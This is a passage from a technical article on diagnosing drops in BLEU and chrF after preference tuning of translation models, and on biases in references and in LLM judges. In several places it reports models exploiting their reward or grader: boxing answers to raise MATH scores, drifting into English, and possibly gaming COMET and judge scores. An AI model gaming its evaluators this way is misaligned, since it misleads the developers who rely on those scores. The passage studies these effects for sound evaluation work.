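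OpenAI called such losses an "alignment tax". To reduce them, it kept training on some of the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning, with the results shown in the last column. For the larger model, prompted without examples, this recovered 10.1 of the 12.7 points and hardly changed how often people preferred the model's answers. Most of the lost overlap was therefore a side effect of training that the preferred behaviour did not require. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a penalty 100 times the default sharply reduced the reward and still failed to restore the scores on two question-answering datasets.

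Decoding settings also have to match between the two runs. Sampling at a high temperature gives more varied text than always taking the most probable word, so different settings can produce a gap that training did not cause.

### Failures that look like drift

A low overlap score may come from outputs that are not translations, or that add other text to a translation. Suppose a model puts "Here is the translation:" before the literal rendering of the subtitle line about history. The four n-gram precisions fall to 9/15, 7/14, 5/13 and 3/12, and BLEU falls from 59 to 41, although the translation itself has not changed. The brevity penalty does not detect the added text because it applies only to short outputs. Precision and recall in chrF are more informative because added text mainly lowers precision, omitted text mainly lowers recall, and paraphrase lowers both.

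The model may also answer in the wrong language. Raj and colleagues tested their model on XQuAD, which asks for answers in the form of a span of text from a passage. The F1 score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with the span a person marked. After reinforcement learning, F1 fell from 36.5 to 17.2 in the Indian languages but rose by 11.7 points in English. The share of Indian-language questions answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The reward covered mathematics, structured data, tool use and multiple-choice questions, and had no term for language. Among answers to the same training prompt, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Those answers may also have differed in correctness or format, so this does not prove that the script caused the higher reward.

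Learned metrics and LLM judges do not reliably catch this kind of failure. Lavie and colleagues found systems that wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task asked for Cyrillic, or Modern Standard Arabic when it asked for Egyptian Arabic. They tested how well automatic measures identified translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, the best automatic measure 74% and CometKiwi 55%. A program that identifies the language and counts the letters in each script takes less compute and is more direct. For Serbian, a developer can also convert the output to Cyrillic and score it again, and if its overlap with the reference returns, the wording had not drifted.

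Answers can get longer without changing language. In a second round, Raj and colleagues rewarded their model using verdicts from a language model trained as a judge. The median XQuAD answer grew from 14 characters to 153, and exact matches with the marked span fell from 12.7% to 3.5%, even though the checker was more lenient by then. F1 fell less, from 17.2 to 15.1. Another version trained with the judge scored higher on F1 but had fewer exact matches, so whether training seemed to have helped depended on the score used.

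Format can inflate a gain as well. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the same model's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, by about 35 points. About 95% of that gain came with a rise in the share of answers the model put in the box the grader looks for, from 55% to 92%. Accuracy among boxed answers barely changed.

A developer should therefore count these failures for both checkpoints and compute the gap twice, once on all segments and once on the segments where both outputs pass the checks. Removing a segment for only one model would break the pairing. The failures still belong in the results because users will encounter them, but they need a different explanation from a change in wording.

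### Splitting the fall

BLEU is a product, so the logarithm of its change is a sum:

log(BLEU after / BLEU before) = log(BP after / BP before) + ¼ Σ log(pₙ after / pₙ before), for n = 1 to 4

Each term gives one component's share of the fall. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before | After | Ratio | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity penalty | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 16% |
| Single words | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 10% |
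| Two words | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Three words | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 25% |
| Four words | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 30% |
| BLEU | 33.9 | 26.3 | 0.78 | 100% |

Shorter outputs account for about a sixth of the fall. Either reordering sentences or replacing words could produce the large share for four-word sequences, since one word in the middle of a sentence belongs to four of them. If the model replaced matched words at random and kept a share q of them, it would keep about qⁿ of the matched n-word sequences. With q = 0.91, that predicts ratios of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.67 for two, three and four words. The actual ratios are higher, as they would be if the replaced words were somewhat clustered, so replacement is enough to explain the fall. Reordering alone would have lowered the precision for longer sequences but not for single words.

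The next split is by domain and language. According to a learned metric, one system in a WMT task on correcting translations improved literary and social media texts but made news and speech worse. Neither change was visible in its overall average. Whether a developer sees a gap can therefore depend on the mix of domains in the test set.

The next step is to examine individual segments. A mean fall of 2 chrF points could come from every segment losing 2 points, which suggests a general change of style, or from 4% of segments losing 50, which suggests failures. Plotting each segment's change in overlap against its change in the judge's score separates segments where the two measures disagree from those where both fell. A developer should read a random sample of each kind. Reading only the segments with the largest rise in the judge's score would over-represent both cases where the judge is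 right and cases where it is badly wrong.

### How probable the references are

Overlap describes the outputs that a model happens to produce. To check whether the model has become less able to write what the translator wrote, a developer can measure the probability it assigns to the reference itself. The developer feeds the reference to each checkpoint token by token and averages the log-probabilities. The averages are comparable because both checkpoints use the same tokeniser.

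*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) applies the same idea to records of human behaviour. In almost every direct comparison, the base model gave people's responses a higher probability than its post-trained version did. The average differences were small (effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models), but they appeared across model families and prompt formats. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from one generation to the next even as the base models improved.

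A model can assign the reference a lower probability and still produce the same output. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference translation uses the second. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities sharpens the distribution to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The reference word is now less probable, but a model that always takes the most probable word writes the same text as before. Recording how often the reference's next word is also the model's most probable word distinguishes this sharpening from a change in wording. If that share is steady while the reference's log-probability falls, the model has mostly become more certain. If both fall, the model's most probable wording has moved away from the reference.

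### Two controlled experiments in translation

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) gave the clearest early demonstration of the gap, before large language models became dominant in translation. The study took ordinary translation models and trained them further with BLEURT, a learned metric, as the reward. The model produced ten candidates for each source sentence, and training raised the model's score for the candidate BLEURT rated highest relative to its score for the one BLEURT rated lowest. A second version used a smoothed form of BLEU as the reward.

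| | German–English | Romanian–English | Russian–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU before | 30.21 | 34.11 | 34.20 | 28.81 |
| BLEU after BLEURT training | 28.94 | 34.17 | 33.07 | 20.75 |
| BLEURT before | 0.167 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
| BLEURT after BLEURT training | 0.195 | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.202 |

BLEU can fall even when the reward compares the output with a reference, as BLEURT does. The model learned to match the reference's meaning, as BLEURT measures it, rather than its wording. Training with BLEU as the reward, by contrast, raised BLEU by less than one point in every pair.

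The human results were much less clear than the metric scores. For three of the language pairs, crowd workers compared translations of 50 sentences per pair from before and after training, with three workers judging each sentence. Across the pairs, the BLEURT-trained model won on coverage (how much of the source's meaning survives) in 23% of cases and lost in 17%. On adequacy it won 24% and lost 22%, and on fluency it won and lost 21% each. With at most 150 cases, the coverage result amounts to about 34 wins and 26 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. For Japanese, where BLEU fell by 8 points and the text changed most, the trained model lost on adequacy slightly more often than it won (29% to 26%). The workers did not need to know the source language and mainly compared the outputs with the reference, so they may have penalized translations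 that departed from it.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 similar and 5 worse. This suggests that much of the lost overlap with the references did no harm, but they chose only segments that BLEURT scored higher and were judging their own system. They also noticed that BLEURT gave quite different scores to two sentences that differed only in a basketball player's surname.

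In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of preference tuning from the effect of better training texts. They repeated Xu and colleagues' CPO experiment, using one QE metric, xCOMET-QE, to choose the preferred and rejected translations from the same candidates. They trained one version of the model by SFT on the preferred translations alone and another by CPO on the pairs. The table gives averages over five translation directions out of English.

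| | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, no human references among the candidates | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, only the model's own candidates | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| CPO, human reference always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |

SFT and CPO used the same preferred texts, but only CPO lowered chrF, so the preferred texts alone cannot explain the drop. CPO could learn to avoid the human references among the candidates. When the team removed those references, chrF no longer fell, but most of the gain on CometKiwi was lost. With only the model's own translations as candidates, CPO kept most of that gain and chrF fell by half a point. For translation into English, chrF rose by about 1.3 points with both SFT and CPO.

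In the last row, the reference was always the preferred text, yet the model moved much further from the references and got worse on both neural metrics. A fall in overlap therefore does not prove that the training data favoured something other than the references. Likelihood displacement is one possible cause, and tracking the probability of the references during training would help to test it. The study had no human evaluation, so it shows how the metrics diverge but not whether readers would have preferred the results.

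### Corrections and style

The same pattern can appear when a second system edits finished translations. In the 2025 WMT correction task, systems tried to improve a machine translation using an automatic assessment of its quality. Lavie and colleagues conclude that correction can improve quality but often moves the text away from human references, though their detailed results are more mixed. Only two of the eight systems raised the average CometKiwi score by more than a rounding error. The better one gained 0.020 but lost 0.58 points of chrF, which measures similarity to the references. The other gained 0.003 and also gained 1.07 points of chrF.

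The evidence for even the 0.58-point loss is weak, because the loss comes entirely from English to Czech, where the system lost 3.46 points. The published change for the other five language pairs is exactly zero, which is implausible for a system that retranslates sentences from scratch. Another system lost 43 points of chrF on English to Russian, while its CometKiwi score fell by only 0.016. Paraphrase is unlikely to cause a loss that large, so a developer who saw it should first look for wrong output or a scoring error.

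Measures of style can detect drift without a reference text for each output. Anand and colleagues, who found that post-trained models share fewer long word sequences with older human text, also ran AI-text detectors on the same continuations. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of texts from post-trained models and 9.2% from base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Because the openings and lengths were matched, neither topic nor length explains the difference. However, a detector measures how recognisable a style is, and a recognisable style can be good or bad.

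Anand and colleagues then measured the average difference between the internal activations of post-trained and base models and removed that component while the post-trained model was writing. For 8 of 11 models, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, so a single component can account for much of the recognisable style. The experiment did not cover translation, but a developer could try the same intervention on a translation model. If removing the component restored the overlap, a general change of style would be a likely cause of the loss.

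### An explanation that needs testing

*Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* shows why we should measure the gap before explaining it. The paper describes a model trained to decide when to look up information before translating. It suggests that supervised systems score higher on BLEU because the metric penalises valid paraphrases and more natural wording.

| BLEU | Model before training | Best supervised system | Trained to look things up |
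|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English idioms | 21.50 | 24.95 | 24.62 |
| English–Chinese, texts needing background knowledge | 45.74 | 55.42 | 52.37 |
| English–German, texts needing background knowledge | 29.40 | 38.38 | 36.84 |
| English–Russian subtitles | 17.01 | 25.01 | 23.66 |

BLEU was higher after training than before in all four tests, so the new system moved closer to the references, though not as far as systems trained to imitate them. The difference for Chinese idioms is 0.33 points on 500 sentences, which may be noise. The difference for English to Chinese is 3 points on 2,000 sentences, which more likely needs an explanation.

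Paraphrase is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the main scores offered in its support cannot confirm it. They come from COMET and an LLM judge, which also formed the reward, so a model that had learned to exploit them would produce the same results. The model's MQM scores, which were not part of the reward, also improved, but a language model assigned those too.

A developer can test the paraphrase explanation. If it is right, output length should be stable, and n-gram precisions should fall roughly as expected from word replacement. People who can read the source should find no more errors in the segments that lost the most overlap than in the others. Much of the lost overlap should return when the outputs are scored against a second reference that words the same meaning differently.

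## Checking whether the references are the problem

The most favourable explanation for a gap is that the tuned model now translates at least as well as the human translators, but in different words. To test this, a developer has to examine the references as critically as the outputs. A reference can mistranslate the source, or follow its wording so closely that the translation reads unnaturally. It can also be a good translation that shares few words with an equally good output.

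### Translationese, errors and a single wording

Translations tend to keep some of the source's word order and sentence structure, and their wording is often simpler than that of texts originally written in the target language. Linguists call this translationese. A reference in translationese shares more n-grams with a literal output than with a natural one, because the reference and the literal output both follow the source. Supervised fine-tuning on such references teaches a model the same patterns. If preference tuning then removes them, BLEU falls even though the text reads better.

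References also contain plain errors. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's translators are professionals, but that their work does not necessarily get as much checking as a sworn or published translation would. A different agency may handle each language pair, and since 2025 the organisers have chosen some of the texts for their difficulty.

Sometimes the translator and the system even work from different sources. For speech in the 2025 campaign, the translators from Czech corrected the automatic transcript against the video before translating it, while the systems received the video and the uncorrected transcript. A system that relied on the transcript could lose overlap with the reference because of transcription errors it didn't make.

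Even a flawless reference records only one wording. BLEU can use several references, counting an n-gram as a match if it appears in any of them. In the subtitle example about history, the idiomatic rendering scored 0 and the literal one 59. With "History echoes, but nobody can turn back the clock" added as a second reference, the idiomatic rendering matches 7 of its 14 words, 3 of 13 two-word sequences, 2 of 12 three-word sequences and 1 of 11 four-word sequences. Its score rises to 20, while the literal rendering stays at 59. A second reference helps only where it uses the same words as the output, and no practical number of references covers every good translation.

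### One system tuned on two kinds of reference

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, tested directly whether the choice of reference can make a better system look worse. For English-to-German news, they used standard references, which were ordinary professional translations, and paraphrased references, which linguists had made by rewording the standard ones as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

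The team rebuilt the winning system from WMT 2019 one step at a time and checked each step against both kinds of reference. In the last step, the system generated 50 candidate translations of each sentence and scored them with 21 translation models and two language models. The team weighted these 23 scores so that the winning candidates had the highest possible BLEU on a development set, using standard references for one version of the system and paraphrased references for the other. Only one version used an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, because ensembling had raised only one kind of BLEU.

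| English to German, 2019 test set | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, another translator's standard reference | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of the first reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of the other reference | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| Human rating of quality, 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

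Twenty professional linguists judged the translations. Half rated the quality of both translations of a sentence while seeing the source. The other half saw only the two translations and chose the more fluent one, or neither. Each group judged 1,000 items, with one rating per item, and the differences in quality and fluency were both highly significant. A developer who relied on the usual reference would have discarded the better system because it scored 5.2 BLEU points lower.

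Changing only the translator lowered the same output's score from 45.0 to 36.7, a bigger change than the gap between the systems. That gap shrank from 5.2 points to 2.3 but did not reverse, probably because both translators wrote in translationese, so their references used different words in a similar style. Only the scores against paraphrases ranked the systems in the same order as the linguists did, and by just 0.3 or 0.4 points. These scores are low and close together, so a developer who uses them needs a large test set and a significance test.

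The outputs show that the standard references had rewarded literal translation. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the system tuned on standard references wrote the literal "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", while the system tuned on paraphrases wrote "Morgen ist alles anders" (tomorrow everything is different). For "You have to tip your cap", the first system's translation was about tilting a cap, while the second used the German idiom about drawing one's hat. But the freer wording was sometimes wrong. In "Thirty-two percent supported such a run", the system tuned on paraphrases translated "run" as "Ansturm" (onslaught), where the plain "Lauf" was right.

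Freitag and colleagues also listed the n-grams that contributed most to the difference in each score. Under standard references, these were stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" ("he said that"), which tend to appear when a translation copies the structure of the source. Under paraphrased references, they were phrases with more content, such as "Menschen ums Leben kamen" ("people died"). Ensembling raised BLEU by 2.5 points on the standard references and lowered it by 0.3 on the paraphrased ones. The team suspects that an ensemble favours average wording because it promotes phrases that all its models agree on.

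*BLEU might be guilty but references are not innocent* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared existing systems and found that BLEU and several other metrics agreed better with human ratings when they used paraphrased references. The tuning experiment shows that developers can also build a better system by following those scores. It covers one language pair and one kind of text, and neither system had any preference tuning. It shows that a 5-point fall in BLEU can accompany a clear improvement, but developers still have to check whether it did in their own case.

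### How human translations rank against systems

For language models, Xu and colleagues made the case against references when they introduced CPO. They scored human references and model translations with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, the same two metrics they used to choose CPO's training pairs. For translation into English, GPT-4 and their own model averaged higher than the human references on both metrics. For translation out of English, the averages were close, but the metrics still scored a model's translation above the reference for roughly 40% of sentences. No people judged the translations in this comparison, and any bias the metrics have toward machine-like text would affect both the case against the references and the training data.

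WMT has human ratings of the references. Its organisers use significance tests to sort systems into clusters whose ranges of possible ranks do not overlap. In 2025, human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them: from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and from Japanese into Chinese. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports 7 of 11 for the year before, along with known problems in the English-to-Hindi reference. The two years covered different languages and texts, so the figures do not measure a trend.

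Two pairs from 2025 show how much the standing of the reference varies.

| WMT 2025 | English to Chinese | English to Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation, mean ESA score | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| Best system | 88.4 (Algharb) | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Systems with a higher mean than the human translation | 10 | 0 |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.23 | 0.69 |

In Chinese, a model can move away from the reference and towards better translations. Algharb is preference-tuned and also selects its output from a pool of candidates. In Icelandic, the reference was nearly ten points better than any system, so a developer has less reason to blame the reference when overlap falls. A good paraphrase would still lose overlap there, but not because the reference was weak.

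Kocmi and colleagues caution that the translators may not have put in the effort that high-stakes work demands, so the results do not show that systems beat the best a human can do. They also caution that these rankings may reflect the annotators' taste in style and vocabulary. The Chinese annotators agreed with one another only weakly, which makes individual ratings unreliable, although each system's mean is taken over about 400 of them. The rankings are further complicated because the second-best Chinese system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had been trained on metric scores.

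Error-based ratings may also give too little credit to good free translation. A researcher with translation experience re-annotated 40 documents of the English-to-Serbian test, covering nine translations, and marked exceptionally idiomatic passages as well as errors. Such passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini's, and around 1% or less in most of the others. The human translation had come sixth in the official ranking, but on the re-annotated documents it was level with the systems that had ranked just below Gemini, though still clearly behind Gemini itself. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the highest share of idiomatic wording, 5.7%, but also had errors in 9.6% of its words, so idiomatic wording doesn't guarantee a correct translation. These annotations reflect only one person's judgment.

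The 2025 results are a reason not to rely on an LLM judge to check the references, even for a developer without human raters. The organisers had GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A score the references in 13 language pairs. The Icelandic reference received the second-lowest average (72.9), although human annotators placed it alone at the top of its table. The Ukrainian reference received the highest average (84.0), but the annotators placed it between fifth and eighth. Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, and Command A scored the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. The organisers suspect that Command A, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic, underrated that reference.

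### Post-edited and from-scratch references

A translator can write a reference from scratch or correct a machine translation. Corrections usually help. In a small validation study, *LocQE* (2026), a paper on quality estimation for software and product texts, had German-speaking language-technology practitioners compare machine translations with their final human post-edits. They preferred the human version 61% of the time and the uncorrected machine version 14% of the time. Some edits are therefore a matter of taste, and a model that doesn't make them can lose overlap with the reference.

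The 2026 campaign included both post-edited human translations and human translations made from scratch, and an automatic judge ranked the post-edited ones much higher. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1-mini to look for errors of fluency, accuracy and consistency without a reference, and ranked all systems in each language pair by the severity of the errors found. Post-edited translations had a mean rank of 1.3 over six pairs, and from-scratch translations had a mean rank of 13.3 over seven. Only Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese had both kinds, and in each pair the post-edited version came 1st and the from-scratch version 15th.

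The FACET team offers two explanations. Post-edited text may be more polished than a first draft, or the judge may overrate text that stays close to the source, as corrected machine output does, and penalise a translator's freer choices. The team could not decide between them because WMT had not yet released the human ratings.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) later analysed those ratings. Among the 44 systems in the 16 language pairs it covered, human translation from scratch came first. Post-edited translation came eighth when every segment counted equally, and second when every document did. The weighting matters because a spoken document is a single segment, while a software document can contain 37. Under either weighting, people did not rate from-scratch translation poorly, as the automatic judge had.

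This favours the reading that the judge penalises free translation, but does not settle the matter. Annotators scored different segments for different systems, and the from-scratch translations covered only a few language pairs, including Icelandic and Estonian, where human translators had also led in 2025. Post-edited translations had fewer marked errors per segment than from-scratch ones (0.81 against 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). The disagreement may be partly due to the judge missing some major errors, which would make the post-edited text seem cleaner.

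Kanojia and colleagues also studied references with little or no human involvement. They had seven models translate each document, used QE metrics to pick the best candidate, and entered the result in the campaign as if it were a system. When the selected translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, human raters scored it within about two ESA points of the strongest systems. When it came from an open-weight model, it scored 14 to 17 points below them. In those segments, a system that matched the reference perfectly would have been much worse than the best systems.

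Such references can also favour the model that wrote them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the set and had the highest chrF against it, although human raters placed it eighth. Yet on the segments that also had a from-scratch human translation, chrF ranked 30 systems about as well with the machine-made references as with the human ones, with rank correlations with human ratings of 0.83 and 0.82. A reference set can therefore rank many systems well and still mislead a developer about one model.

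### Summaries that readers preferred to the references

Summarisation researchers met the same problem earlier, because their standard news datasets reuse existing text as reference summaries. In CNN/Daily Mail the references are the bullet-point highlights that accompanied each article, and in XSum they are the articles' opening sentences. ROUGE, the usual string metric for summaries, measures overlap with these texts.

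In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), Goyal, Li and Durrett compared an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with models trained on such datasets. GPT-3 had lower ROUGE scores, but readers clearly preferred its summaries. Preference tuning had already produced a similar result on Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues report that people chose the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF over the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

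In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid freelance writers to write better reference summaries of the news articles. Raters judged the language models' summaries to be on a par with the freelancers'. Raters in earlier comparisons did prefer the models' summaries to the original references, but partly because those references were poor.

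### Testing the references in a new case

The most informative check is to rate the references blind. The developer gives raters who can read the source three unlabeled translations of each segment in random order: the model's output before preference tuning, its output after tuning, and the reference. The order of the mean ratings then narrows down the explanation.

| Order of mean ratings, best first | What it suggests about the fall in overlap |
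|---|---|
| Tuned, reference, untuned | The model has overtaken the references, so overlap is a poor guide at this level |
| Reference, tuned, untuned | The model improved in different words, though the references are still better |
| Reference, untuned, tuned | Tuning made the translations worse |
| Untuned, tuned, reference | The references are weak, and tuning still made the translations worse |

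Ratings of individual references allow a finer test. If errors in the references cause the gap, it should shrink when the developer keeps only segments whose references scored well. If it persists, paraphrase or a real decline is more likely. Some references score low because a rater was harsh that day, so picking the segments with the lowest-rated references and then using the same ratings to compare those references with the tuned model would make the model look better than it is. Using a second rater's scores for the comparison avoids this, and WMT collected two ratings per segment for most language pairs in 2025.

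To test whether paraphrase and style explain the gap, the developer scores both checkpoints against a second translator's version and against a paraphrase of the original reference. If the gap shrinks with the second translation and disappears or reverses with the paraphrase, as it did for Freitag and colleagues, literal references are a plausible cause. The paraphraser should see the source, or any mistranslation in the original reference will survive the rewording. The n-grams that no longer match are also easy to list. Lost reporting phrases and connectives suggest a change of style, but if names, numbers or negations are missing, the developer should check accuracy more closely.

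Language models can write paraphrases and extra translations cheaply, but the GPT-5.5 result is a reason to use a model unrelated to the one under test. The references also need checking. Before Kanojia and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, 54 of the 198 references their selector chose for Kazakh were not in Kazakh, and nearly all of those were in fluent Russian.

The direction of translation also matters. Older test sets often combine texts originally written in the source language with texts written in the target language and then translated into the source language. Freitag and colleagues scored their two systems on both halves of such a set.

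| BLEU, English to German | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written in English | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Texts written in German | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| Both together | 43.4 | 41.6 |

Where the reference was original German, the system that people preferred also had the higher BLEU score, by 2.8 points. This reversal isn't visible in the combined score, so a developer with a mixed test set should report the two halves separately. Human ratings should use texts originally written in the source language, as WMT's do, because translated sources are simpler and therefore easier for every system to translate. But the references for such texts are themselves translations, so translationese can distort string metrics.

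Of these checks, only the blind rating measures the tuned output's accuracy directly, because people score the output as well as the reference. In English to Chinese, ten systems beat the human reference, but the lowest-ranked system that WMT's annotators scored was nearly 12 points below the reference. Paraphrased references don't remove this limit, because a translation that omits a "not" or changes a surname loses only a few n-grams under any reference. Its BLEU score may stay high even though its meaning is wrong.

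## Checking the judges, both models and people

A judge may consistently prefer the tuned model's text because of something other than its quality, such as its length. To test this, a developer varies one feature, holds the rest as constant as possible, and sees whether the verdicts change. A bias can falsely favour the tuned model only if the feature differs between the two sets of outputs. Tuning often changes length, formatting and style, but not the order in which the judge reads the outputs, so order bias favours one model only if its outputs tend to appear in the same position.

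### Display order

Swapping the order of two texts cannot change which one is better, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong at least once. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to four models' summaries of 200 Guardian articles. Four LLM judges compared the summaries in pairs, in both orders, and always had to pick one. The verdict flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Most judges favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after.

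*Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses a different measure, the distance between 50% and the first position's share of wins. Across 21 judges, it ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The measure detects only a consistent preference for one position. A judge that flipped half its verdicts, favouring each position equally often, would score zero, so a developer should also report the flip rate.

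Results on order bias in newer judges conflict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in any 2026 LLM judge it tested. *BayesJudge* (2026) found very little in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a great deal in Claude Haiku 4.5. When order affected Haiku's verdict on a pair of summaries, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. Developers therefore have to test the judge and prompt they use.

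The usual control for order bias is to show the judge the two responses in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge declare a tie and had it assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced order disagreements by 44 to 65%. A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the scores in a grading rubric and found that balancing the order improved agreement with people only for judges with a strong order bias.

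### Length

When Zarei and colleagues let the models choose the length, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then set a target length for the summaries of each article. A program counted the words and sent summaries back for revision until they were within 10% of the target. The revisions were needed because only 7 to 60% of first drafts met the target, depending on the model. With length controlled this way, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average difference was about one word.

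The 74% figure can reflect quality as well as bias, since a longer summary may contain more useful information. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated length from quality by building pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The judges differed in how they treated padding, but all five preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases when the shorter answer was a truncated version of it.

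One control is to compare only outputs of similar length. Another is to keep every pair and fit a regression:

log-odds(tuned output wins) = a + c · log(length of tuned output / length of untuned output)

The last term is zero when the outputs are equally long, so σ(a) estimates the win rate at equal length. For example, a = 0.2 means a win rate of 55%. The estimate is unreliable if the tuned outputs are nearly always longer, because the regression has to extrapolate to equal length.

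### Formatting

Soumik also compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold text. Averaged over both positions, the bias towards Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure is consistent with no preference.

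To control for formatting, evaluators can strip the markup from both outputs and ask the judge to compare them again. This control matters most for chat and summaries. A translation should usually keep the formatting of its source, so added headings or bullet points are better counted as errors.

### Text from the judge's own family

A judge may often choose its own family's outputs because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge answers from all four, with no model judging its own answers. The table shows the average support for two families, where 1 means a family won every comparison.

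| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the family's answers from its own judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Support for the same answers from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Support from the family's judge for the other families' answers | 0.460 | 0.501 |

The first two rows have the same answers but different judges, and comparing them shows a bias of 7.6 percentage points for both the Qwen and Yi families. The average over all four families is 6.7 points. Comparing the first and third rows instead makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

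The judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across all the experiments, which included German-to-English translation, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results remained statistically significant.

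The remaining bias varies by judge and by language. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, compared each of its three judges with the average of the other two on the same outputs and found a small self-preference, mostly in Google's judge. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports stronger self-bias in low-resource languages, where each model relies on a narrow set of patterns that makes its output recognisable.

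When a judge compares a model's outputs from before and after tuning, both come from the same model family, so much of any preference the judge has for that family should cancel. The judge can still favor the tuned model if tuning moved its text closer to the judge's own style, for instance because a model related to the judge wrote or selected the training data. A second judge can control for this if its family is unrelated to the tuned model and to any model that wrote or selected the training data.

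### Whether tuning gives judges the writer's taste

Using a judge from a different model family would not help if post-training gave every model the same preferences. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Post-training also makes writing more predictable. If it also made judges favour predictable writing, they would prefer text from post-trained models regardless of its quality.

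In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this idea on the two model families whose stories had become more predictable in training, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each checkpoint judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The checkpoints ran from the base model to DPO, and OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning. Base models follow instructions poorly, so no judge had to write an answer. The researchers ended the prompt just before the letter of the better story, compared the probabilities of "A" and "B", and averaged over both orders. They then fitted

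p = a + b · (difference in surprise) + c · (difference in log length)

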